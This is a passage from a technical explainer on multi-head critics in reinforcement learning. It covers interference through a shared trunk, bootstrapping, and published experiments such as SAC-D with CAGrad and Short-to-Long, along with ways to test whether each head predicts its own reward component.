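| 4 | 1.45 | 4.81 |
| 6 | 1.14 | 4.96 |
| 10 | 1.01 | 5.00 |

Head A's predictions get worse for two steps, even though the second step also trains it on its own target. They recover once B's error has shrunk and A's private weight has fallen to offset the larger trunk weight.

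Bengio, Pineau and Precup (2020), in *Interference and Generalization in Temporal Difference Learning*, define interference as the inner product of the gradients of two training losses. For squared errors this equals

$$\rho = \delta_A\, \delta_B\, \nabla_\theta Q_A \cdot \nabla_\theta Q_B$$

A positive $\rho$ means that a small step on one loss also lowers the other. In the example, $\rho$ is zero at the start because $\delta_A$ is zero, yet the step moves head A by 0.4. The inner product of the output gradients alone, which Bengio and colleagues also measure, is 1, so it detects the link. The link can help or harm head A. If A's target had also been 5, the same step would have moved head A toward its target.

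The formula describes one small step of plain gradient descent. With momentum, which mixes earlier gradients into each step, B's past errors can keep moving head A after B reaches its target. Predicting a whole training run is harder. *Bridging Neural Tangent Kernel Analysis and Reinforcement Learning for Deep Function Approximation* (2026) notes that theories built on these inner products normally assume training on the full dataset, whereas reinforcement learning uses small batches of data that shift over time.

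### What makes interference worse

Unequal reward scales are an obvious cause. In Lunar Lander, for example, the penalty for one crash equals the total penalty for 3,333 frames of side-engine thrust. *Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution* (2025) trains its critic on the sum of the heads' squared errors, a natural choice for such networks. Under that loss, multiplying one component's reward by 10 multiplies its errors by 10. The weights in its head must also grow about tenfold, which makes the gradient of its output with respect to the shared layers ten times larger. The component's effect on every other head can therefore grow a hundredfold.

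A designer can penalize a crash by 100 using either a reward of −100 with weight 1 or a reward of −1 with weight 100. Both give the same total reward, and accurate heads would lead to the same policy. But if training uses the unweighted components, only the −100 reward sends large errors through the shared layers, where they can change the other heads' outputs.

Separate heads help with reward scale in the last layer, but they don't remove this problem because their gradients still update the same shared layers. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026), which trains image generators on three rewards, compared a critic with one output for all the rewards to one with a head for each. Separate heads did better on all three rewards, which the paper attributes to less interference and a better fit to each reward's scale.

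Interference also gets worse when the gradients of two losses point in opposing directions. *Ray Interference* (Schaul, Borsa and colleagues, 2019) shows that this can happen even when little is shared. Its smallest example is an agent that faces one of two situations and must pick the matching action. The agent has three adjustable weights, and the two situations share only one of them. Yet the *cosine similarity* of their gradients, which runs from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for identical ones, is −0.5 throughout training. At that angle, following the sum of the gradients makes one component worse whenever the other's gradient is more than twice as long. Learning then becomes "winner-take-all", and the weaker component stalls or regresses until the stronger one has nearly finished learning. The example trains a policy directly and has no value heads, but the geometry is the same for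 two losses that share a trunk.

Rare events can produce large errors. Suppose one component gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent stays upright. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a head that predicts no fall outputs about 100. When the agent falls, the episode ends and the target drops to about zero, so the error is about 100. That one transition can change the shared layers as much as 100 transitions with errors of 1.

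MacGlashan and colleagues traced poor learning to this cause in Ant, a simulated four-legged robot that seldom fails even before training. When they stopped episodes from ending early, the critic's errors shrank substantially. They suggest that an undivided value suffers less because its components partly cancel, whereas a multi-head critic trains on each component's full error.

Finally, the trunk may have too few features. For example, a trunk might have one unit that can output any number for each of two states. Each head multiplies that number by its private weight, so the ratio between the heads' outputs must be the same in both states. The table shows values that break this rule, along with the outputs that minimise the summed squared error.

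| | Head A, correct | Head A, best fit | Head B, correct | Head B, best fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 1 | 1.04 | 5 | 4.99 |
| State 2 | 1 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.20 |

Head A would predict the correct values in both states if it were trained alone. When it is trained with B, its prediction for state 2 falls almost to zero, and further training cannot fix this. The scale of the components' values determines which head loses accuracy. If B's correct values were 1 and 0, head A's best fit in state 2 would be 0.72.

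Khan (2026), in *Capacity and Redundancy Trade-offs in Multi-Task Learning*, proves a general limit of this kind for networks that learn several prediction tasks from one shared representation $Z$:

$$\sum_i I(Z;Y_i) \le C + TC$$

The left side adds up the information that $Z$ carries about each task's correct answer $Y_i$. $C$ is the most information that $Z$ can carry about the input, and $TC$, the *total correlation*, measures how much the answers overlap. If nine unrelated tasks each need 2 bits, the shared representation must carry at least 18 bits, but related tasks can use the same bits.

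Experiments outside reinforcement learning have found less interference between tasks in larger networks. In *Provenance Networks* (2025), interference between two tasks was strongest in small image models, while a model with about 80 million parameters could share up to 48 percent of them between the tasks with little loss in performance. *Disentangling Transfer and Interference in Multi-Domain Learning* (2021) found that each increase in network size reduced interference by less than the one before.

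### How bootstrapping passes the error on

Head A recovered in the one-unit example because its target stayed at 1. A bootstrapped target changes during training because it includes the head's own prediction for the next state. Suppose B's training raises head A's output for some state from 1 to 1.4. With a discount factor of 0.9, the target for the preceding state rises by 0.36, and once head A has learned that target, the target one step further back rises by 0.324. Head A's own training therefore spreads the error that B's update introduced to earlier states. With $\gamma = 0.99$, an error of 0.4 can still add 0.36 to a target ten steps earlier.

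Bengio and colleagues argue that interference may fade in ordinary regression as the weights converge, but compounds under one-step bootstrapping. Their experiments support this mechanism, but they measured interference between states in a single value function, not between heads. Achiam and colleagues describe how such errors could keep growing. If an update raises the predictions for actions missing from the data, those predictions raise the targets for earlier states, and training on these targets may raise the predictions for the missing actions again.

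Many agents compute their targets from a second copy of the network that changes slowly. Later updates can therefore correct a bad update before it affects the targets, but an error that persists will eventually enter the copy too.

### From a trunk error to a new policy

So far the policy has been fixed. In the stop/go task with a penalty of *p* = 9, the correct outputs for "take" in the second state are 10 for head A and −9 for head B, a total of 1. For "leave" they are 2 and 0, a total of 2, so the agent leaves. Now suppose training on another state changes the trunk slightly, so that head A outputs 11.5 for "take". The total for "take" rises to 2.5, and the agent chooses it instead.

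One step earlier, head A's joint-policy target for "go" rises from 1.8 to 10.35 and head B's falls from 0 to −8.1. A 1.5-point error in head A has moved head B's target by more than five times as much, even though head B had no error. If head B still outputs 0 for "go", its error is now 8.1, which causes another large update to the trunk.

Whether the agent recovers depends partly on the data it collects. If it reaches the second state and chooses "take", it receives 10 from A, and training lowers the estimate of 11.5. Suppose instead that interference had lowered head A's output for "leave" from 2 to 0.5. The agent would again switch to "take", but it would collect no new data on "leave" unless it explored, so the error could last much longer.

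Tang and Berseth (2024), in *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect*, analyse a feedback loop in agents with a single value output. They call changes in a network's output on inputs outside the current training batch *churn*. Churn in the values changes the policy, churn in the policy changes the values, and both bias the next update. They cite an earlier finding that a single update changed the preferred action in about 10 percent of an agent's stored states. Since this happens even with one value output, not every sudden policy change in a multi-head agent is due to leakage between components.

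In Schaul and colleagues' example, long stalls in learning required both interference and an agent that generates its own data. Supervised training with the same opposed gradients didn't stall, and reinforcement learning without shared weights stalled much less often.

### When every head fits exactly

If the network has enough capacity, data and training for every head to match its expected joint-policy target exactly for every state and action, the expected errors are all zero, and so is the average update. Single transitions can still produce errors if the task or policy is random, so the step size has to shrink for the weights to settle. Once they settle, each head outputs the same values as a separate table would, with no interference through the shared trunk.

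Each head's values still depend on the policy as much as they would with exact tables. The heads' gradients may also still overlap, so interference can return as soon as a new reward or policy creates new errors.

*Understanding and Improving Information Transfer in Multi-Task Learning* (Wu, Zhang and Ré, 2020) proves a related result for linear regression. If the shared layer has at least as many units as there are tasks, some setting of the weights gives every task exactly the solution it would have reached alone. Two units would be enough for the two-state example above. The last trunk layer of the Lunar Lander critic has 256 units for nine reward components, so it is probably wide enough. But the earlier layers still have to compute the right features, and training may not find a perfect solution even if one exists. Even with a perfect fit to the training data, features learned for one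 component can still distort another's output in states the agent has never visited.

### When sharing helps

A trunk wide enough to keep every task separate isn't always desirable. Wu and colleagues point out that a task with little data may overfit when it is trained alone, while a narrower shared layer lets it benefit from other tasks' data. In Lunar Lander, crashes become rare as the agent improves, but the velocity component supplies a training signal on every frame. If training on that signal makes the trunk represent speed and altitude well, the crash head can learn its prediction from fewer crashes.

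Training similar tasks together doesn't always help, though. Wu and colleagues trained one regression task together with another whose correct solution was nearly the same. The second task helped when its inputs varied in the same directions as the first's. When they varied in different directions, it hurt at first and helped only once it had much more data. Heads in one critic usually avoid this mismatch because they all train on the same states and actions. Their targets can still require different features, and a head with large errors can overwrite features that a head with smaller errors needs.

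## What have experiments on shared trunks found?

A one-unit trunk shows that interference can happen, but not how much it matters in an agent of realistic size. A clean test would hold the policy fixed, train the same heads with and without a shared trunk, and compare each head's output with the returns later observed for its component. Each of the main experiments so far covers only part of this test. Most compare the performance of whole agents, which is an indirect measure because the heads' errors can cancel and performance can drop for reasons unrelated to the trunk.

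### Splitting the critic of a standard agent

MacGlashan and colleagues started from soft actor-critic (SAC), a widely used algorithm that gives the agent a bonus for keeping its actions partly random. Their split version, SAC-D, has one head per reward component and one more for the randomness bonus. They compared the two on eight simulated control tasks: Lunar Lander, two versions of a two-legged walker, and five tasks with other bodies, including Ant. The tasks already compute their rewards as sums, so the researchers only had to give the learner each term separately. They used previously published SAC settings and trained each method ten times per task.

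The simplest split version scored significantly below SAC. MacGlashan and colleagues found a problem in its training targets rather than in the shared trunk. SAC trains two critics and builds its target from the lower of their two predictions, because an agent that seeks high predicted values tends to choose actions whose values its critic overestimates. The simple version applied this rule to each head separately. Suppose the two critics predict the following for the next state, with equal weights.

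| | Landing | Crash | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic 1 | 90 | −4 | 86 |
| Critic 2 | 84 | −1 | 83 |
| Lower value for each head | 84 | −4 | 80 |

SAC would use 83. Taking the minimum for each head separately and adding the results gives 80, which is lower than either critic's total. A sum of separate minima is too low when the critics disagree about different heads, which is the reverse of the own-greedy overestimate.

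The correction is to use all the heads of whichever critic has the lower total. This doesn't change the trunk, and agents that store their values in tables would need it too, so the simple version's poor scores are not evidence of trunk interference.

The correction creates a small link between the heads. In the table, the landing head's target uses critic 2's prediction of 84. If critic 1 had predicted −8 for the crash component, its total would have been 82, and the landing head's target would have used 90 instead. So an estimate about crashes can change the landing target even if the policy and the trunk stay the same. The effect can't exceed the disagreement between the two critics, so it should shrink as they converge.

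With the correction, SAC-D performed about as well as SAC or slightly worse on every task except Ant, where it did much worse.

### The failure on Ant and its repair

The trouble on Ant came from the large errors caused by its rare early episode endings. When MacGlashan and colleagues removed those endings, both SAC and SAC-D scored higher, and most of the gap between them disappeared.

This is good evidence that the large errors caused the damage, but weaker evidence that they caused it by passing from one head to another. When an Ant episode ends, the agent stops collecting its forward reward, its reward for staying healthy and its control cost together. The head for each of these components then has a large error of its own, which could destabilise it even in a separate network. An agent with a separate critic network for each component would have helped to distinguish the two explanations,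 but the benchmark didn't include one.

A method from multi-task learning, *conflict-averse gradient descent* (CAGrad), repaired the failure. An ordinary update follows $g_0$, the average of the gradients $g_i$ of the heads' losses. For a small step in direction $d$, the drop in head $i$'s loss is proportional to $g_i \cdot d$, so a negative product means that the head gets worse. CAGrad searches the neighbourhood of $g_0$ for the step that does most for the head that would benefit least:

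$$\max_{\|d-g_0\| \,\le\, c\|g_0\|} \; \min_i \; g_i \cdot d$$

The constant $c$ sets how far the step may depart from the average, and MacGlashan and colleagues used 0.5. Searching over all possible steps would be slow in a large network. CAGrad instead looks for one weight $w_i$ per head, with non-negative weights that sum to one, and minimises

$$g_w \cdot g_0 + c\,\|g_0\|\,\|g_w\|, \qquad g_w = \sum_i w_i g_i$$

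The two problems have the same solution. For any fixed weights, the best step within the allowed distance is $g_0$ plus a vector of length $c\|g_0\|$ in the direction of $g_w$, and the expression above gives the objective value at that step.

Suppose two heads share two trunk weights and have the gradients $g_1 = (4, 0)$ and $g_2 = (-1, 1)$. Their average is $(1.5, 0.5)$. Its dot product with the first gradient is 6 and with the second is −1, so an ordinary step makes the second head worse. CAGrad corrects the average using only the second head's gradient, which gives the step $(0.94, 1.06)$. The dot products are then about 3.8 and 0.12, so both heads improve. The new step equals $0.5\,g_1 + 1.06\,g_2$, so the larger gradient gets about half as much weight as the smaller one, whereas the average weighted them equally.

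The agents showed the same pattern in training on both Ant and the harder walking task, where CAGrad tended to give a component's gradient less weight the larger that component's loss was. This is consistent with CAGrad resolving conflicts between heads, but also with it simply shrinking unusually large updates. A head for rare falls has its largest errors when it has something to learn, so holding back its gradient protects the other heads but may slow its own learning.

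CAGrad also slowed training. On the harder walking task, SAC ran 174 training steps per second, SAC-D ran 142, and SAC-D with CAGrad ran 26. Splitting the critic reduced speed by 18 percent, and adding CAGrad brought the total reduction to 85 percent because the agent has to solve a small optimisation problem at every step. MacGlashan and colleagues used a general-purpose solver and expect that a different one could be faster.

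On that same task, a two-legged walker crossing pits and other obstacles, SAC-D with CAGrad clearly beat SAC. Its slow training could have been the reason, because the agents collected data and trained in parallel, which gave a slower trainer more fresh experience per training step. MacGlashan and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with exactly one training step per environment step. SAC-D with CAGrad was still ahead after a million steps, on average over ten runs.

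So a critic with many heads on one trunk can outperform an undivided critic, possibly because the extra predictions help the trunk learn useful features. MacGlashan and colleagues make no strong claim about when to expect a gain. SAC-D without CAGrad did not show the same advantage on this task, so splitting the reward was apparently not enough by itself. Over all eight tasks, SAC-D with CAGrad scored slightly higher than SAC, but its scores varied more between runs.

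### The same critic with two training signals

SAC and SAC-D differ in both the number of outputs and how they train those outputs. Chistiakov and Yanovich (2026), in *Equal-information evaluation of credit assignment in modular financial reinforcement learning*, kept the network the same and changed only the training signal. Their agent manages a simulated account with two assets. At each step it chooses a position size of 0, 10, 25 or 50 percent for each asset, giving 16 possible actions. Fixed forecasting models determine whether each position bets on a rise or a fall.

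The reward has four components: the account's growth, and penalties for new losses from its peak, for trading volume and for estimated risk. The critic has four outputs and 468 weights, which is consistent with a trunk that has 24 inputs and a single layer of 16 units. In that case, the heads share 400 of the weights. The critic predicts the value of a state under the current policy, without a separate value for each action.

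Write $\delta_j$ for the error of head $j$ against its bootstrapped target. One version of the agent trains each head on its own component, and the other trains only the sum:

$$\ell_{\text{component}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{j=1}^{4} \delta_j^2, \qquad \ell_{\text{scalar}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\sum_{j=1}^{4} \delta_j\Big)^2$$

Both versions start with the same weights, use the same random draws to select actions and maximise the same total reward. The researchers ran 30 paired simulations under each of seven market conditions. The market's behaviour stays the same in one condition and shifts during the test in the other six, four of which include a shift in risk.

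Component training led to worse decisions when the risk shifted. The table shows the results of component training minus those of scalar training. Chistiakov and Yanovich widened the intervals to about 99.2 percent to allow for six planned comparisons. Risk-adjusted return is the average return minus a penalty for its variance, and a basis point is a hundredth of a percent.

| Outcome | Difference | Interval |
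|---|---|---|
| Risk-adjusted return, risk shifts (basis points per step) | −0.062 | −0.113 to −0.024 |
| Largest fall from a peak, risk shifts (percentage points) | +1.5 | +0.5 to +2.9 |
| Net return, risk shifts (percentage points) | −1.5 | −2.8 to −0.5 |
| Risk-adjusted return, stable market (basis points per step) | −0.022 | −0.055 to +0.001 |

In the stable market, the interval includes zero, so the result is inconclusive.

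Why would more detailed feedback hurt? Chistiakov and Yanovich point out that component training also penalises errors that cancel in the sum. Suppose the growth head is 5 points too high, the loss head is 5 points too low, and the other two are exact. The scalar loss is zero, so scalar training changes nothing. The component loss is 25, and its gradient changes the trunk. A little algebra separates the two parts. With $\bar\delta$ for the average of the four errors,

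$$\ell_{\text{component}} = \tfrac{1}{4}\,\ell_{\text{scalar}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{j=1}^{4} (\delta_j - \bar\delta)^2$$

The second term measures how much the heads' errors differ from one another. It has no effect on the composite value, but a 16-unit trunk has to use some of its limited capacity to reduce it. Chistiakov and Yanovich suggest that if some components are noisy, fitting these differences may lead the trunk to learn unstable correlations, and that training on the sum alone avoids this.

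They present this as a hypothesis. Under the formula, component training also gives the total error only a quarter of the weight, which may matter even though the optimiser adjusts its step sizes. Once the two critics differ, the agents also act differently and learn from different data. The researchers also tried PCGrad, which removes the part of each head's gradient that directly opposes another head's. Averaged over the seven conditions, it recovered 0.008 of the 0.060 basis points that separate component from scalar training. If conflicting gradients were the main problem, one would expect a larger gain.

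The result also has limited practical importance because the experiment compares two small critics, neither of which helped its agent do well. A rule that requested 25 percent in each asset beat the agent with component training by an average of 0.28 basis points per step and the agent with scalar training by 0.22.

The critic led to better decisions, but as with van Seijen and colleagues' DQN, scalar training leaves the individual heads without a reliable meaning.

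By contrast, the image-generation study *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* found that separate heads beat a single output on all three rewards: how well the image matches the prompt, how much people would like it, and whether it contains the requested objects in the right arrangement.

| Reward | Separate heads | Single output |
|---|---|---|
| Match with the prompt (CLIP) | 0.290 | 0.280 |
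| Human preference (HPSv2.1) | 0.344 | 0.314 |
| Correct objects (GenEval) | 0.499 | 0.424 |

The comparison gives one number per cell and no intervals, so it is hard to say how much of the difference would appear again if the experiment were repeated, though the gap on the last reward is large, at about 18 percent. Several differences between the two studies could explain why they disagree. The image critic starts with the features of a pretrained image generator, so it probably has capacity to spare, and its rewards have different scales, which separate heads can adjust to. The single-output critic also lacks the extra heads, whereas Chistiakov and Yanovich kept all four. Both image critics share a trunk, though, so their comparison concerns the outputs and can't show how the heads would have done in separate networks.

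### Separate networks against a shared trunk

Che, Ivanovic and Pavone (2026), in *Short-to-Long*, did make that comparison, on 57 Atari games. The network's heads all predict the same reward and differ only in the discount factor, which is 0.75, about 0.92, about 0.97 or 0.99, giving horizons from roughly 4 steps to roughly 100. Only the head with the longest horizon is used to choose actions. The other heads can therefore affect the agent's play only through the features they provide, whereas in ordinary multi-head agents every head counts in the choice.

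Che and colleagues' own method, Short-to-Long, uses four complete networks. Each passes the activations of its layers to the network with the next longer range, which adds them to its own. The longer-range network can use these features, but its training errors don't flow back to change them. For comparison, they also trained an agent with all four heads on one trunk, and a wider version of that agent with as many weights as the four networks together.

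The table also includes the single-value agent used as the starting point and two variants of Short-to-Long. Scores are averaged over the games and four runs per game, on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is a human player. The two variants' scores are the full method's score minus the reported differences.

| Agent | Weights | Final score | Average over training |
|---|---|---|---|
| One value, one network | 80 million | 0.93 | 0.32 |
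| Four heads, shared trunk | 80 million | 1.02 | 0.36 |
| Four heads, wide shared trunk | 321 million | 1.03 | 0.35 |
| Four networks, no transfer of features | 321 million | 0.96 | 0.32 |
| Four networks, transfer, errors flow back | 321 million | 0.97 | 0.33 |
| Four networks, transfer, errors blocked (Short-to-Long) | 321 million | 1.06 | 0.40 |

Short-to-Long beat the ordinary shared trunk in 147 of 228 paired runs. The average of the middle half of the paired differences in final score was 0.032, with a 95 percent interval from 0.014 to 0.067. Network size doesn't seem to explain the advantage, because quadrupling the trunk's weights raised the final score only slightly and lowered the average score over training. This counts against the idea that making the trunk wide enough will stop the interference, though a larger network may also be harder to train.

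The rest of the table shows that sharing can also help. The shared trunk with four heads did better than both the single-value agent and four networks that exchanged nothing. In the fully separate variant, the network that plays learns almost as if the other three didn't exist, so its score is close to the single-value agent's, as expected. The extra heads evidently helped the one that plays, and complete separation removed that help. The best variant let useful features through but kept the training errors out.

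The comparison between one trunk and four networks isn't perfectly matched, because the two designs weight the four losses, limit gradient size and scale updates differently. Short-to-Long also passes features along a chain, which has no equivalent in a single trunk.

Che and colleagues avoided these problems with a narrower experiment. They trained pairs of networks, one short-range and one long-range, on the 52 games they hadn't used for development. They trained each pair in two versions with the same starting weights, initial outputs, loss weights and gradient limits. The versions differed only in whether the long-range network's errors could change the short-range network's features. Blocking those errors raised the average score over training by 0.082 (interval 0.019 to 0.174) and helped in 42 of the 52 games. It raised the final score by 0.114 (interval 0.006 to 0.256).

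This is probably the cleanest evidence that one value's training errors can spoil features that another value learned. Whether the result carries over to reward components depends partly on scale. An agent that earns 1 point per step has a value of 100 with a discount factor of 0.99 but only 4 with a factor of 0.75. Che and colleagues analysed a simplified model in which every head shares one direction in feature space. With their Atari settings, a head with a discount factor of 0.99 pulls on that direction 11.6 times as strongly as a head with a factor of 0.9. Reward components of very different sizes would create a similar imbalance, while components of equal size might not. But all four Atari heads predict the same points over different time ranges, so they should share more features than heads for, say, fuel use and crashes, and less related components could interfere more.

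Blocking the errors with the four networks added only about 12 percent to the training time on Atari, where running the game takes longer than evaluating the networks.

### Measuring the predictions

Chistiakov and Yanovich also compared prediction errors directly, although not with value heads. Small networks forecast how an asset's price would move and how well a trade would turn out once the market had filled the order. One design used two separate networks with 210 weights in total, and the other used a single network with a shared layer, two outputs and 212 weights. They tested four market conditions and two ways of defining the second forecast, with 20 simulations each.

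The shared network's combined error was within 3 percent of the separate networks' error in all eight cases, lower in five and higher in three. Adding PCGrad to the shared network made almost no difference. Sharing therefore had little effect on the combined error, although one forecast may have improved while the other got worse. The networks were trained on outcomes observed after a short delay, without bootstrapping. If bootstrapping compounds interference, as Bengio and colleagues argue, interference should be milder here than in a critic, but the experiment did not include a bootstrapped version for comparison.

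A prediction can also look accurate on one measure and inaccurate on another. Singh (2026), in *Goal Retrieval versus Action-Value Ordering*, studied critics that score how well an action leads toward a goal. A *contrastive* critic learns to tell the goals that an agent later reached from unrelated ones. On eight simulated tasks, two such critics did this correctly for 96 to 100 percent of pairs. They ranked actions much less accurately. In a simple maze, Singh had each critic rank the same 64 candidate actions and compared the result with the ranking from a reference trained on values. One contrastive critic reached a rank correlation of 0.23, where 1 is perfect agreement, while a critic trained by bootstrapping on values reached 0.90.

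Singh also added bootstrapped value training to that contrastive critic as a second objective, but still used the critic's original score to choose actions. The correlation rose from 0.23 to 0.37. In a two-dimensional test problem with known correct values, the same addition seemed to make the choices worse. The average loss relative to the best available action rose from 0.64 to 0.86, although results varied so much between runs that the difference may be chance. Choosing actions at random gave an average loss of 0.57.

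Singh varied architecture and training objective independently and attributes most of the large gap between the contrastive critics and the value-trained critic to the objective. Architecture was another possible cause because the contrastive critics process the action and the goal in separate encoders, while the value-trained critic processes both in one network.

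## How can one test whether a head reports only its own reward?

People who use separate heads to explain an agent usually assume that each head reports one reward. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022), for example, notes that the heads can share several lower layers but describes each head as calculating action values under its own reward function. At best, this is true in the limited sense that the head predicts its component's return under the joint policy. A designer can test whether a head does this, but the available tests detect different things.

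| Test | Detects policy dependence? | Detects trunk interference? |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the head with measured returns | No, an accurate head passes | Only as error, which can have other causes |
| Freeze the policy, change another component's reward, retrain the heads | No, by design | Yes, and identifies the component |
| Compare with a head trained alone in its own network | No, if both use the same frozen policy | Only the net effect of all other components |
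| Decode other components from the trunk | No | No, shows only that the information is there |
| Edit the trunk's activations | No | No, shows only what the head uses |

### Heads without a target of their own

All five tests assume that each head was trained on its own component. Some networks have one output per component but a loss that compares only the weighted sum with a target:

$$\ell = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\sum_i w_i Q_i(s,a) - y\Big)^2, \qquad y = R + \gamma \sum_i w_i Q_i(s',a')$$

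For any function $c(s,a)$, adding $c/w_1$ to the first head and subtracting $c/w_2$ from the second leaves the weighted sum of the heads unchanged in every state. The target, the loss and the agent's choice of action therefore stay the same. For the careful descent in Lunar Lander, the correct landing, crash and fuel values were 98, −2 and −12, which total 84. Heads that output 48, 48 and −12 also total 84, and more data would not give the correct set a lower loss. The component rewards enter the loss only through their total, so the labels on the heads have no effect on training. The initial network weights and the course of training determine how the total is divided among the heads.

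Restricting each head's inputs limits what can shift between the heads' outputs. If the first head receives only one part of the state, the second receives only another, and the two parts vary independently, then only a constant can shift between them. Heads on a shared trunk all receive the same activations, so this limit doesn't apply to them.

*TPPO* (2026), a method for training language models to reason, uses a critic that builds a value from an initial term plus a series of increments. When each part had its own output head, different training runs divided the value differently between the two parts, and training was less stable than with one shared head. The initial term was also much larger and more variable, while the increments looked about the same. These parts aren't reward components, but they can trade off against each other in the same way.

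Asking whether the crash head is accurate makes no sense for heads trained this way, including those of the finance critic trained on its total, because training never tied the crash head to crashes. Training each head against its own target, as *Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution* does, removes the ambiguity, because moving 50 points from one head's estimate to another's then gives both heads an error.

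With one-step bootstrapping, however, a constant offset produces only a small training error on most steps. If a head's predictions are too high by $c$ everywhere, its targets are too high by $\gamma c$, so the error on an ordinary step is only $(1-\gamma)c$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a 50-point offset produces an error of half a point. The full 50 points appear only on the last step of an episode, where the target contains no prediction. If episodes rarely end, a head can therefore keep a wrong offset for a long time while its training errors look small, so it is worth checking its predictions against actual returns.

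### Comparing a head with measured returns

For this test, the designer freezes the policy, runs the agent, and adds up one component's discounted rewards from each state onward. The policy must match the one in the head's training target, including any exploration, and each episode must run to its end.

A single return $G_i$ is a noisy measurement of the value. For an output $\hat{Q}_i$ in a given state, the average squared difference is

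$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat{Q}_i - G_i)^2\big] = (\hat{Q}_i - Q_i^{\pi})^2 + \mathrm{Var}(G_i)$$

so even a perfect head will seem to have errors. For rare events, the noise is a serious obstacle. The careful lander crashes in 2 percent of its flights, so its crash return is −100 in those and 0 in the rest, with a standard deviation of 14. Suppose interference has moved the head from −2 to −1.8. To measure the true average with a standard error of 0.1, half the size of that shift, the designer would need about 19,600 flights from the same state.

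MacGlashan and colleagues compared the heads of a trained Lunar Lander agent with the returns it received, and most matched well. Near the end of an episode, every head's output went flat. This was right for most components but wrong for landing, whose value should keep rising as the reward approaches. The landing head's output didn't rise because the simulator waits many steps after touchdown before it gives the landing reward. The craft sits still during the wait, so the network gets the same input at every step, with no information about how close the reward is.

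The researchers added an input that measures how long the craft has been still. They then collected 2,000 flights from one fixed policy and trained two new value models on the landing returns, one with the extra input and one without. They tested both models on the last 25 steps of 200 further flights, all of which landed successfully.

| Model's inputs | Root-mean-square error (points) | Correlation with returns |
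|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.61 | 0.521 |
| With time since stopping | 1.05 | 0.996 |

The two measures complement each other, because a head that is 50 points too high everywhere can still have a perfect correlation.

This was ordinary prediction error, because the new models predicted only the landing return and no other component could have leaked into them. The size of the error is consistent with this. If the 100 points arrive on the last step, the correct value climbs from about 79 to 100 over those 25 steps, and the best constant prediction would be off by about 6.4. The model without the extra input did only slightly better. The landing head in the original agent shared its trunk with other heads, so it may also have had some leakage. Scoring that head on the same 200 flights would show whether its error exceeds 5.61.

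A missing input can look like a conflict inside the network. In *Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics*, Liu, Meng and colleagues (2026) studied agents that train on many versions of a task at once. The same input can have a high expected return in one version and a low one in another, so a critic that doesn't receive the version as an input learns an average that is wrong for both. They gave the version's index to the critic but not to the actor. For a two-legged walker on unfamiliar terrain, the mean return rose from 90.7 to 155.6 with one design and 190.4 with another. Using a separate network for each reward component wouldn't have fixed the problem, because every network would have lacked the index.

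The crash head output values above zero even though the crash reward is never positive, and this error is harder to diagnose. It was worst when MacGlashan and colleagues cut the replay buffer (the past steps that the agent trains on) from a million steps to 20,000.

The correct crash value for an agent that seldom crashes is just below zero, so a small error from any source can push the head's output above zero. A short buffer may also contain very few crashes, which leaves little data to correct the head. MacGlashan and colleagues mention bootstrapping from invalid predictions as a possible cause, which can also happen in a single-head network. Trunk interference could also be the cause, because the other components keep changing the trunk while the crash head gets little useful data.

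Capping the crash head's target at zero and penalizing positive outputs kept its predictions negative, and the agent learned to fly just as well. This fix doesn't reveal why the predictions had been positive, since the cap removes positive targets whatever their source. It can also hide an error, because an output of −0.5 satisfies the constraint even if the correct value is −2. Training a crash head alone on the same data stream with the same small buffer would be more informative. If its output still went above zero, leakage wouldn't be needed to explain the problem.

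### Freezing the policy and changing another reward

The most direct test for trunk interference changes one other component's reward and nothing else. For the crash head, it could go like this:

1. Freeze the policy and record its behaviour, with each component's reward stored separately.
2. Train all the heads on these data, using the frozen policy's next action in every target.
3. Multiply the recorded fuel rewards by 10, or shuffle them between steps, and train again from the same initial weights with the same batches.
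4. Compare the crash head's outputs in the two runs.

Neither the policy nor the crash rewards have changed, so the correct crash values are the same in both runs. Separate tables would give a difference of exactly zero. In a shared network, the difference

$$D_{\text{crash} \leftarrow \text{fuel}}(s,a) = \hat{Q}_{\text{crash}}(s,a;\, R'_{\text{fuel}}) - \hat{Q}_{\text{crash}}(s,a;\, R_{\text{fuel}})$$

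measures how far the change in fuel rewards moved the crash head. Neural network training can amplify tiny differences, so the designer also needs to know how much the head varies when only the random seed changes. Measured returns can then show whether the fuel data made the crash head better or worse.

The earlier two-state trunk example is a small version of this test. Raising head B's correct value in state 1 from 1 to 5 moved head A's best fit in state 2 from 0.72 to 0.04. The policy never changed, so the entire shift came from interference in the trunk.

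If the policy can change during the test, a head's output may change because the policy did. Head A's drop from 9 to 1.8 in the stop/go task, for example, would not have happened with the policy frozen at "take".

The same thing can happen on a larger scale. In *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026) trained an agent on Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft. The agent earns 1 point for each of 22 achievements, such as mining a diamond, and gains or loses 0.1 when its health changes. In 69 percent of episodes, it ended the game by walking into lava. After the researchers added a 2-point penalty for death, the agent stopped doing this and collected diamonds more often. Their critic has a single output, but an accurate diamond head would probably have shown higher values after the change, even though the diamond reward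 was still 1 point.

Some details of a training algorithm can let fuel rewards affect the crash head even when the test is meant to exclude the policy's influence. If the target uses the next action with the highest composite value, new fuel rewards can change that action and therefore the crash head's target. SAC-D creates a similar link by bootstrapping from whichever critic has the lower total, so the test should use one critic or fix the choice in advance. Limiting the overall size of the gradient also links the heads, because large fuel errors then shrink the crash head's updates.

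No published study, including work from 2025 and 2026 on probing agents and redesigning critics, appears to have run this test on a critic with one head per reward component. The closest is *CrystalBox* (Patel, Abdu Jyothi and Narodytska, 2023), which explains the decisions of two trained controllers, one that picks the quality of a video stream and one that sets how fast a sender transmits data. *CrystalBox* replays recorded network conditions with the policy frozen, adds up each component's later rewards, and trains one network with a branch per component to predict these totals. The components are quality, quality changes and stalling for video, and throughput, latency and loss for data transmission.

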